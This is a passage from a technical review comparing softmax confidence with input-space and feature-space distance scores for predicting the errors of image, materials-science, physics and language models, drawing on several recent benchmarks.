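SNGP also uses distance but did much better, because its uncertainty comes from its class probabilities and so also reflects how close the choice between classes was. Postels and colleagues say SNGP consistently beats softmax, though the two performed almost equally in the simulator. The test is a little unfair to DDU, whose inventors recommended using entropy alongside density to catch ambiguous inputs, but it does show that density alone is a poor error score.

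Jaeger and colleagues compared scores across more kinds of failure. For a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, they report the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a lower figure is better. These are some of their results:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
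| Lymph node tissue, new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Softmax confidence was better than Mahalanobis distance at catching errors on known classes in all twelve comparisons, which covered ordinary images, corrupted images and unseen varieties of a known class. Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests with new classes, where every output on a new-class image counts as an error, but its lead was modest, and it did worse on wildlife photographs with unseen species. The tissue row matters most for a hospital whose main worry is a new stain, and there Mahalanobis distance let through about 50% more errors than confidence did.

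Some published comparisons may even understate how well softmax confidence detects errors, because of a rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found. Computers usually store the probabilities with 32 bits, and an accurate network gives many outputs a probability so close to 1 that it is rounded to exactly 1, which leaves those outputs tied. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an error AUROC of 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. A distance score with an AUROC between those two values would look better than confidence only because of the rounding.

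Results on medical images are similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared softmax confidence with more elaborate scores on a range of medical data sets and found that none consistently beat it. Methods known to be better at recognising unfamiliar data were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a later medical benchmark with shifted images in which no single score was best across settings.

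### Atypicality at equal confidence

A score that loses to confidence could still improve it. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose that a model should report how *atypical* an input is as well as how confident the model is. They define atypicality as

a(x) = −max over y of log p(x | y),

where p(x | y) is the density of class y at x. An input is atypical if it would be unusual for every class. They estimate the densities with the same Gaussian model that Mahalanobis distance uses, so the two scores rank inputs in the same order.

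Confidence and atypicality together distinguish cases that either measure alone would group together. A picture that could be a hog or a comic book may be typical but get low confidence because it is ambiguous. A toy hog may get high confidence even though the training data contained nothing like it, and that confidence deserves less trust.

To test this, they ran a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs mixed with ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys, origami and other renditions of the same classes. They grouped the images by confidence and atypicality and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. For outputs with confidence between 0.66 and 0.94, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 in the most typical fifth of images and by 0.35 in the most atypical fifth. An output with a confidence of 0.85 would therefore be right about 81% of the time in the typical group and 50% of the time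 in the atypical one. With a penalty of 4 for a mistake, the threshold is 0.8, so the user should act on the typical output and abstain on the atypical one. Above a confidence of 0.94, the effect was smaller, and the gap rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

The most atypical fifth probably contains a large share of the renditions, so part of this gap comes from mixing two collections. But accuracy also fell steadily with atypicality on ImageNet alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that, in the simple case of logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and plenty of data, overconfidence grows with an input's distance from the centre.

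Their remedy is to shrink confidence more for atypical inputs:

log p′(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log p(y | x) + S_y + constant.

Here S_y is the adjustment for class y, and φ is a factor that depends on atypicality. Suppose two classes have equal adjustments and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If φ is 1, the probabilities stay the same. If φ is 0.5, they become proportional to √0.9 and √0.1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The method fits the correction on labelled examples, so actual errors determine how much atypicality matters. In a test on skin lesions, it improved performance across skin tones without any record of patients' skin tones.

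### How much distance adds to confidence

The largest recent benchmark suggests that the gain is small. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores on five ImageNet networks. For each network they used 77 shifted test sets: 75 kinds and strengths of corruption, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks find hard. These are average AUROCs for errors on three of the networks:

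| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Canary (confidence and distance) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance ranked errors worse than guessing, although Müller and Hein had found that it detected unfamiliar images well with a network of that kind. Their remedy, scaling the feature vectors to length 1, raised its AUROC only from 0.423 to 0.456, so the vectors' lengths are not the main problem. TrustScore was among the strongest scores that use distance alone. It compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, so, like confidence,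 it measures how close the choice between classes was.

Shin and Kim explain why such distances add so little to confidence. Training spreads the classes apart along certain feature directions, and the read-out uses those directions to compute the class probabilities. A distance dominated by the same directions therefore largely repeats information already in the confidence. In their tests of several kinds of distance, comparing an input with training images of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised the AUROC by an average of 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone. When they combined distance with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, though it remained important on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A.

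Their own score, Canary, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from the input to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts confidence and distance into percentiles. Let s_m be the share of correctly classified validation images with lower confidence than the input, and s_r the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

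S = w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r,

and a lower S means a less reliable output. Suppose w is 0.9. An input with s_m = 0.25 and s_r = 0.5 scores −1.32. One with s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.54, so it ranks as less reliable despite the network's higher confidence, because it is very unusual for its predicted class.

Shin and Kim choose w using only familiar validation images. The chosen values ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, which gives confidence most of the weight. On their main measure, a version of the area under the risk-coverage curve that corrects for accuracy, Canary matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests. But the AUROC gains in the table are small, from less than 0.001 to 0.009. They were largest on natural shifts and for networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly.

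These small gains are compatible with the large effect of atypicality. Shin and Kim computed the AUROC separately within each shifted test set, so it does not measure how well a signal distinguishes a harder set from an easier one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with renditions, so distance can help identify the harder group in their data. A hospital that receives slides from several laboratories also has mixed data, so it may gain more from adding distance than the average gains Shin and Kim reported.

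Adding distance to other signals can make error prediction worse. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary images from the same dataset. Confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance to the centre of the predicted class. A logistic regression on confidence and entropy reached 0.924, but adding distance lowered this to 0.881. Gogulapati suggests that the drop may have occurred because the regression fits error probabilities instead of optimising the ranking that AUROC measures. The regression was also fitted on only 76 errors. The result comes from one training run with a crude distance measure, so it is stronger evidence against this combination than against using distance in general.

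Shin and Kim acknowledge that neither confidence nor Canary can detect a shifted input that looks typical of the wrong class. If a dog has the features of an ordinary cat, the network will classify it as a cat with high confidence, and the dog will be close to actual cats in feature space. Shin and Kim suggest adding signals from outside the feature space, including some computed from the raw input.

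## Tests on materials, molecules and physical systems

Chemists and materials scientists can measure the distance between inputs with agreed descriptors, such as the electronegativity of the elements in a compound, which they chose because these properties affect how the compound behaves. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so these fields allow a fairer comparison between input space and feature space than images do.

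Errors are also easier to study here because the outputs are numbers, so the size of each error can be measured. The true value usually comes from density functional theory, a standard way of calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics. Researchers can calculate it for almost any compound, though this can take a long time. A network that predicts a single number gives no class probabilities, so softmax confidence, which beat distance on most image tests, is not available.

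Researchers use these models to screen large pools of candidate compounds and pass the promising ones on to slow simulations or laboratory work. Because they are looking for something new, abstaining on every unfamiliar compound makes little sense. They need to know which new compounds the model can predict reliably.

### Leaving out an element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models on all materials except one group and tested them on that group. (Kangming Li, who led this work, is not the Li of the dog-and-cat experiment.) A group might be all compounds that contain magnesium, all those with an element from one row of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain symmetry. Three databases, each with 76,000 to about a million materials, provided over 700 of these tasks. The main quantity to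 predict was the formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements.

They scored accuracy with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the group's mean scores 0. A negative score is worse than that guess.

One of the models was ALIGNN, a *graph neural network*, which treats a crystal as a network of atoms joined by bonds and learns its own features. On the Materials Project database, it scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left every compound of one element out of training. XGBoost, a much simpler model that combines decision trees and uses 273 hand-made descriptors, did so on 68%. ALIGNN still scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the training data left out the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. New symmetries were easier than new elements, and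 ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every one tested. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into one of a different symmetry class while hardly moving its atoms, so removing all cubic crystals from the training data leaves many near-copies behind.

The models can handle a new element because their input describes each element by its properties, such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table. A model trained on beryllium and calcium, the elements above and below magnesium, can place magnesium between them. LLM-Prop, a language model that takes a text description of each crystal, lacks this information about similarity because it treats each element as a separate word. It was the worst model on most of the tasks where an element was missing from the training data, despite good accuracy on ordinary test materials. Li and colleagues suggest the lack of similarity information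 as a possible cause.

Results were poor for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and R² was negative for the first two. When Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first one's errors, the corrections for all three elements depended mostly on composition and much less on crystal structure, which suggests that the chemistry of these elements doesn't carry over from the others. But ALIGNN's errors were systematic. It overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen compounds, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. These outputs were therefore still usable for ranking candidates, but not for estimating the energy itself.

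### Two meanings of out-of-distribution

To explain why most of these tasks were easy, Li and colleagues distinguished two kinds of OOD data. A test set is *statistically* OOD if some attribute, such as which elements occur, has a different distribution than in the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if it lies outside the region that the training data cover in the model's representation space. All 700 tasks are statistically OOD, but they need not be representationally OOD.

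To test for the second kind, they compressed each material's representation to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. They then made a kernel density estimate of the training data on this two-dimensional map and counted a test material as covered if the density at its position exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Left out of training | Representation | Share covered by training data |
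|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | ALIGNN's learned features | 76% |
| Oxygen | ALIGNN's learned features | 13% |
| Hydrogen | ALIGNN's learned features | 13% |
| Materials with five or more elements | ALIGNN's learned features | 92% |
| Fifth row of the periodic table | fixed descriptors | 93% |

The 24% of magnesium compounds that fell outside the covered region had a much lower R² than the rest. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 inside the region and close to 0 outside it. So some predictions within a task can be much better or worse than its overall score suggests.

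The magnesium result is about feature space, because the map came from the features of a network trained without magnesium, while the fifth-row result is about input space. Li and colleagues show that both kinds of map can be useful, but no task in the table has both, so we can't tell from it which is better.

The difference in R² may also exaggerate the difference in accuracy, since R² depends on how much the true values vary. If a model's typical error is 0.1 and the energies have a spread of 1, R² is 0.99. With the same errors and a spread of 0.2, R² is 0.75. Li and colleagues checked accuracy more directly for the fifth-row task by plotting the size of the error against density. The average error tended to fall as density rose, but individual errors varied widely at any given density, and they say better measures are needed.

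More training data did not improve predictions for materials that the training data did not cover, and sometimes made them worse. In the largest database, Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free training materials from 10,000 to a million. ALIGNN's error on ordinary test materials fell steadily, but its error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. Its errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero with the smaller training set and shifted towards overestimates with more data. The error kept falling for materials with five or more elements, which the training data mostly covered.

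This is a problem for any cut-off on input distance. If the descriptors stay the same, adding training examples can only reduce the distance from an input to its nearest training example or leave it unchanged. By that measure, the hydrogen compounds moved slightly closer to the training data, while the predictions for them became much worse. A cut-off that worked for one version of a model may therefore be too loose for the next.

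### Fifteen detectors on crystals

The detectors that work on images did very badly on materials in a recent benchmark. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained four kinds of graph network to predict five properties. For each of 15 rules, such as "contains oxygen" or "has a cubic crystal", they split the materials into two groups and kept the smaller one out of training. After they dropped groups with fewer than 50 materials, 264 combinations of property, network and rule remained.

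They ran 15 detectors on each combination, all using the network's learned features. These included nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. The positives for the AUROC were the materials from the held-out group. The best detector was cosine similarity to the closest training example, with a mean AUROC of 0.531. The other fourteen averaged between 0.496 and 0.526.

To test whether the detectors or the features were at fault, Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier, or *probe*, on labelled features to tell ordinary materials from held-out ones. Yucen Li and colleagues had done the same with image networks. If the probe succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain the information and the detectors failed to use it, but if the probe fails too, the network has probably discarded the information.

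| Property | Linear probe | Best detector (cosine) | Mean of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Highest vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

They blame the detectors for the first two properties and the networks for the other three. Results for the first two vary widely around their averages. The probe clearly beat chance in just over a quarter of the combinations, sometimes approaching a perfect AUROC of 1, and was near 0.5 in most of the others. The gap between the probe and the best detector also averages only 0.03 to 0.04. Under a stricter definition that Yu and colleagues also report, neither property would count as a clear failure of the detectors.

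They explain the difference with physics. The refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so a network that predicts it has to retain that information. The bulk modulus, which measures resistance to being squeezed, depends mostly on density and the average stiffness of the bonds, so a network can predict it well from these and discard the rest. That would be harmless feature collapse, since ALIGNN's average error on the bulk modulus was 0.060 for ordinary materials and 0.061 for held-out ones, which left hardly any extra errors for a detector to find.

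Detection improved when the held-out group was harder to predict. Among the 153 combinations in which the error rose, each doubling of the ratio of held-out error to ordinary error was associated with an increase of about 0.18 in the AUROC of cosine similarity. This ratio explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. Nobody can use it to decide in advance whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires the true values for the new materials.

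The most useful result for deciding when to trust a model comes from abstaining on the materials that a detector ranks as most unusual. Yu and colleagues measured this for eight detectors on a scale where 0 matches abstaining at random and 1 matches abstaining on the worst predictions first. The averages ran from 0.14 for the length of the feature vector to 0.37 for a method that measures how badly a material fits the main patterns in the training features. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.36. These gains are modest but well above zero, so the scores carried some information about which materials the network would get wrong, even though the same kinds of score could hardly recognise the held-out groups.

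### A reason for caution about the averages

Two of the 15 rules, "cubic" and "high symmetry", should give identical results. Crystallographers number the symmetry types of crystals from 1 to 230, and both rules select types 195 to 230. ALIGNN's errors on the bulk modulus are identical under the two rules. On the shear modulus, its error on the held-out group is 1.75 times its ordinary error under the "cubic" rule but slightly below its ordinary error under the "high symmetry" rule. The variation between training runs is far too small to explain this difference, so at least one of the two shear modulus results must be labeled with the wrong group.

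If some of the held-out groups were in effect random samples, no detector or probe could beat 0.5 on them, and the results would look the same as if the network had discarded the relevant information. ALIGNN's error on held-out halides (compounds of elements such as fluorine and chlorine) was nearly four times its ordinary error for the shear modulus but no higher than ordinary for the bulk modulus. The physical explanation may account for this difference, but a mistake in the groups would too. Yu and colleagues have released their groups and features, so others can check for such mistakes.

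Two of Yu and colleagues' results don't depend on the doubtful groups. Where the probe scored between 0.7 and 1, the groups must really have differed, and they report that cosine similarity mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 there. They also ran two detectors on groups from an earlier benchmark, which were chosen differently. One test held out materials with rare values of the refractive index. The average error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but both detectors were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.509 for nearest neighbours. A material can have an unusual refractive index without having unusual features, especially if the network hasn't learned what makes it unusual.

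### When a new group is not new

Li and colleagues found that density in representation space separates good predictions from bad ones, while Yu and colleagues found that distances in feature space are close to useless for spotting held-out groups. The two findings are compatible. Take the magnesium compounds, and imagine a detector that ranks the 24% outside the covered region above every ordinary test material but can't distinguish the other 76% from ordinary ones. Its AUROC for recognising magnesium compounds would be

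0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62.

That is a poor score for a detector that has picked out exactly the compounds the model predicts badly. For materials with five or more elements, 92% of which are covered by the training data, the same calculation gives 0.54, about the average score of the best detector in *MOOD*. Yucen Li and colleagues object that such detectors answer the wrong question, and their objection applies equally to this test.

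A group held out by a human-chosen rule may be familiar in both spaces. In several of Yu and colleagues' combinations, the high-symmetry crystals were closer to the mean of the training data than a random sample of ordinary materials was, as measured by 132 fixed descriptors, such as the average electronegativity of the elements in a compound. A random sample differs from the training mean only by chance, so the "new" group had no detectable difference in these descriptors. This evidence is weak, because the high-symmetry rule is one of the two with conflicting results, and because the descriptors record composition and ignore how the atoms are arranged. Li and colleagues' fifth-row task is stronger evidence. The training data contained no fifth-row elements, such as silver or tin, but 93% of the compounds containing them lay where training examples were plentiful. Someone who knew only that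 these elements were missing from the training data might well have refused to trust the predictions.

An alternative is to use descriptors to define which materials count as new. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, grouped materials by descriptors of their structure and held out one cluster at a time, or picked out materials in sparse regions, which gave 1,375 tasks. Held-out clusters aren't always harder to predict. When Yu and colleagues held out one cluster at a time, the average error on the refractive index was 0.429 for ordinary materials and 0.408 for the held-out clusters. For one of their methods, Tan and colleagues therefore chose the number of clusters that made the errors largest on most of their data sets. This gives hard tasks, but the groups were selected for being badly predicted, so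 a reliability score that does well on them may do worse on the compounds found in a real search.

### Descriptor distance against feature distance

Most of the comparisons so far test only one space, but a few studies measure both input distance and feature distance for the same model and inputs. Chemists often use "feature space" for the descriptors and "latent space" for the network's internal representation. In this report, feature distance still means distance in the learned representation.

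Using feature-space position to judge when to trust a model in chemistry goes back to Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*. Their network predicted the energy difference between the high-spin and low-spin arrangements of the electrons in transition metal complexes, which have several molecules attached to a central metal atom such as iron. They trained it on 1,901 computed examples with 155 descriptors each.

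The test used 116 complexes that other chemists had made and characterised, chosen to differ from the training data. Some contained elements that were rare or absent in training. The average error was 8.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.5 on the training data, but the errors varied widely. For 24 of the complexes the error was no larger than 1.5, and for 12 it was above 20. A score that reliably separated the accurate predictions from the inaccurate ones could therefore help a great deal.

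Janet and colleagues accepted only the predictions for complexes close to their nearest training examples, and tightened the cut-off step by step. With descriptor distance, they could keep 64 of the 116 complexes at an average error below 6, but no cut-off brought the average below 5. With feature distance, they could keep 76 at an average error below 6, and a stricter cut-off lowered the average to 3 on about 30 complexes.

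Their explanation is that many of the 155 descriptors have little to do with the spin states, and that feature distance largely ignores those descriptors. Better descriptors narrow the gap. In earlier work with a more carefully engineered set, the same group used descriptor distance to keep the average error on new complexes to 4 or 5.

The test is small, and the difference at an average error of 6 is only 12 complexes. The cut-offs also came from looking at the errors, so the figures show how well each distance could have worked, but not how well a chemist choosing a cut-off beforehand would have done.

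Distances have no natural link to the units of the error. Janet and colleagues supplied one by assuming that the errors at feature distance d follow a normal distribution with variance

σ₁² + d × σ₂².

After they fitted the two constants on about 20 of the test complexes, 77% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 8% were beyond two. A perfect normal model would have 68% and 5%. An ensemble of ten networks had 44% within one standard deviation and 23% beyond two, so it was much too confident. Part of the advantage over the ensemble comes from the fitting, since they did not adjust the ensemble's spread to the new complexes. Feature distance correlated with the size of the errors about as strongly as the ensemble's spread did.

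Feature distance signaled a large error for one complex but missed a similar error for another. For an iron complex, the network predicted −34.7 when the true value was −1.4. The ensemble put the standard deviation at 4.3, while feature distance put it at 17.2, a much better warning. For a manganese complex with four water molecules attached, the network predicted −45.5 when the true value was −77.4, an error of more than 30. Feature distance gave a standard deviation of 9.4, near the bottom of its range, because the complex was close to the training data in feature space.

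### Why coverage can't choose between them

Tests on networks that solve physical equations seem at first to show the opposite. A *physics-informed neural network* learns to match measurements and to satisfy a known equation. Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested such networks on equations with known exact solutions, so they could compute every error. Each input is a position, with two coordinates for the Allen–Cahn equation and three for the Helmholtz equation. The training data were 300 and 600 noisy measurements, respectively, at random positions.

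They built intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They first used each distance directly as the uncertainty, then applied conformal calibration, which rescales the intervals using errors on labelled examples held back from training.

| Equation | Distance between | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | positions | 100% | 96% |
| Allen–Cahn | learned features | 84% | 95% |
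| Helmholtz | positions | 100% | 95% |
| Helmholtz | learned features | 12% | 92% |

The 12% coverage for feature distance mostly reflects its units. The training points may be 0.1 apart in space and 0.001 apart in feature space, and neither number measures the error in the solution. Multiplying every feature distance by a hundred would raise the coverage without changing which points are ranked least reliable. Input distance had the opposite problem, with intervals far wider than necessary.

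After calibration, the two distances give nearly equal coverage, but this doesn't show that they are equally good, because calibration would give about the right coverage even with a "distance" that was the same everywhere. Yu, Ho and Wang also picked the nearest training points by position in both cases and changed only the space in which they measured the distance to those points, so their method can't find a training point that is far away in position but similar in features.

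Once two scores have the same coverage, the better one is the one with narrower intervals. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, made this comparison. An *interatomic potential* predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, which lets researchers simulate molecules without repeating the full quantum calculation. They used QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules, and calibrated both distances in the same way. These are the average interval widths in thousandths of an electronvolt per molecule:

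| Confidence level | Descriptor distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| 95% | 111.3 | 99.9 |
| 99% | 201.6 | 147.0 |

Feature distance and descriptor distance work equally well for 68% intervals, but for 99% intervals, feature distance gives intervals that are 27% narrower. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the large errors, which were rarer at small feature distances than at small descriptor distances.

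The half-width of each interval is q × d, where d is the average distance to the nearest training examples and q is a single factor for all molecules, large enough to cover the required share of the calibration errors. Suppose the intervals have to cover an error of 60 on one molecule. If that molecule is at distance 1, q must be 60, and an ordinary molecule at distance 4 gets an interval of plus or minus 240. If the molecule with the large error is at distance 3, q can be 20, and the ordinary molecule gets plus or minus 80. At 68% confidence, the calibration can leave the largest errors uncovered, so their distances hardly matter, but at 99% it has to cover nearly all of them. Feature distance is therefore most useful to someone who needs to avoid rare, large mistakes.

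These results are for test molecules from the same collection as the training data. To test the method on unfamiliar molecules, Hu and colleagues trained a network only on molecules without fluorine and tested it on molecules with fluorine, one of the elements that Li and colleagues had also found hard to predict. The average feature distance rose from 3.8 to 13.9, so the intervals became more than three times as wide. But the errors grew more than the intervals did, and intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 26%.

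The distance clearly marked the molecules as unfamiliar, but it badly underestimated the prediction errors. Hu and colleagues suggest also distrusting the interval when an input is farther out than 90% of the calibration molecules. In their test, this clearly separated the fluorine molecules from the others, but it also rejected about a tenth of the ordinary ones. They call it an ad hoc remedy and don't promise that it will work elsewhere. When they added the most uncertain fluorine molecules to the training data and retrained, the predictions became more accurate and the coverage moved back towards 90%.

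## Language models: training-text counts and hidden-state distances

A language model reads a prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In input space, one can count how often words from the prompt or answer occur in the training text. In feature space, one can measure the position of the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The prompt and answer need separate measurements because an ordinary question can lead to a very unusual answer. Many of the model's errors are *hallucinations*, fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source text.

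### Counting phrases in a trillion tokens

Nikhil Kandpal and others showed in 2023 that language models are less accurate on questions about people and things that rarely appear in their training text. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts of how often phrases appear in the training text can also flag individual wrong answers. They used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because its developers also published the training text. That text has 1.3 trillion tokens, too many to search from start to finish for every phrase.

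A *suffix array* makes the counting fast. It lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that run from there to the end. Suppose the whole training text is "to be or not to be":

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Each occurrence of a phrase begins one row, and sorting puts those rows next to each other. "To be" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The software finds the first and last of these rows by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. With 1.3 trillion rows, each search takes about 41 halvings.

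Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using such counts. *QuCo-RAG* (2025), which uses them to decide when a model should look up documents before answering, describes newer tools that return them within milliseconds. One tool's index is less than half the size of the text itself. A bigger obstacle is that the developers of most leading models don't publish their training text.

Zhang and colleagues turned the counts into scores in two ways. The first averages the counts of all the short token sequences in a question. One of their example questions asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The sequence "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times in the training text, and "for the Communist" occurs about 56,000 times. "Manifesto", which the model splits into "Man", "if" and "esto", occurs 1.6 million times. That word accounts for 94% of the total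 for the five sequences they list for this question, so the average hardly reflects the rarer phrases.

The second score measures how predictable each token is from the ones before it:

log [(count of the sequence + ε) / (count without its last token + ε)].

The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. The score is at most 0, which it reaches when the last token always follows the others. But if the training text contains neither the sequence nor its beginning, the ratio is ε/ε = 1 and the score is again 0, so an unseen phrase gets the same score as a perfectly predictable one. In one set of questions, 44% of the five-token sequences and 21% of the four-token ones never occur in the training text, so nearly half of the unseen five-token sequences would also have an unseen beginning and score 0. Zhang and colleagues found that five-token scores did worse than three- and four-token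 ones. They attribute this to the scarcity of exact matches, but the way the formula scores unseen phrases may also have contributed.

### What the counts add to the model's own confidence

The tests used three sets of questions. In TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the model has to answer from memory. In CoQA, it receives a passage and usually has to copy a short answer from it. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a reference answer.

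Zhang and colleagues compared the counts with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the text counterpart of softmax confidence. For example, if the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the answer scores (ln 0.9 + ln 0.4)/2, or about −0.51. This average separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single count. Counts of the question's phrases reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 on the open questions and had no measurable link to correctness on CoQA. The count of the answer itself was a strong signal on CoQA, but it weakened when they also accepted answers that only partly matched the reference.

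They then trained small classifiers to recognise wrong answers, with and without the counts. Half of the examples were wrong answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. These are the best results from their main comparison, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Questions | Log-probability only | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.733 ± 0.066 |
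| CoQA | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The gain is large only on NQ-Open, and its size depends on the baseline. The decision tree scored 0.733 with counts and 0.552 without them, a gain of 18 percentage points. But a plain cut-off on log-probability scored 0.642, which reduces the gain to 9 points. The results also varied a great deal between runs. The accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 33 questions each, which would explain the variation.

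The evidence that the counts helped is stronger under the looser definition of a correct answer, where the best accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 0.521 ± 0.026 to 0.652 ± 0.023. However, log-probability was close to useless in that test, so nearly any relevant information would have improved on it.

Some of the improvement came from catching cases where the model wrote "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in its prompt, instead of an answer. The decision tree isolated a group of 57 wrong answers that included these cases, because the marker's token count falls in a narrow range. A simple check for "Q:" would catch the same failure without requiring the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text.

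### Common phrases and missing phrases

Very frequent answers were often wrong, but among less frequent ones, a higher count tended to go with correctness. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorised phrases and templates among the most frequent answers, whereas the rarer answers tend to be the names of real people and things.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how an association that is common in the training text can cause errors by outweighing the evidence in the prompt. Suppose the training text favours one answer over another by 9 to 1, while the prompt favours the second by 4 to 1. A model that multiplies these odds still favours the first answer by 9 to 4. But the 9 to 1 odds reflect how often people write about each answer, which can be very different from how often each is right. For example, people write more about Sydney than about Canberra,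 the capital of Australia.

A count of zero is also a weak warning. Even in CoQA, whose questions had the fewest sequences missing from the training text, a quarter of the five-token sequences never occur there. One is "asked king to send him", which any English speaker understands. Language models routinely handle such phrases by combining familiar parts, and an exact count misses paraphrases.

### Neighbours in meaning

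A sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, can match sentences that share few words. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) used two kinds of encoder, a general one and one trained on the task itself, to find the closest training example for each test example. One test question asked who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government. The general encoder matched it to a training question about who heads the executive branch of the government. The task-trained encoder matched it to a question about who began the Reformed movement in Zurich, which has a different subject but also asks for a person.

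As with images, training brings examples with the same label closer together. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Copying the label of the nearest training example was right 46% of the time with a general encoder and 89% with the task-trained one. The fully trained model was right 90% of the time, so the nearest examples' labels probably add little to its answer.

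Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether models do better on inputs close to the training data. They measured each test example's average similarity to its five nearest training examples, using the general encoder. They then compared the most similar 30% with the least similar 30%, separately for examples whose nearest neighbour had the correct label and those whose neighbour had a different one. These are the model's accuracies:

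| Task | Same label: least similar | Same label: most similar | Different label: least similar | Different label: most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (sentence pairs written to fool models) | 63.5% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| MRPC (do two news sentences mean the same?) | 90.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| MNLI | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 95.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

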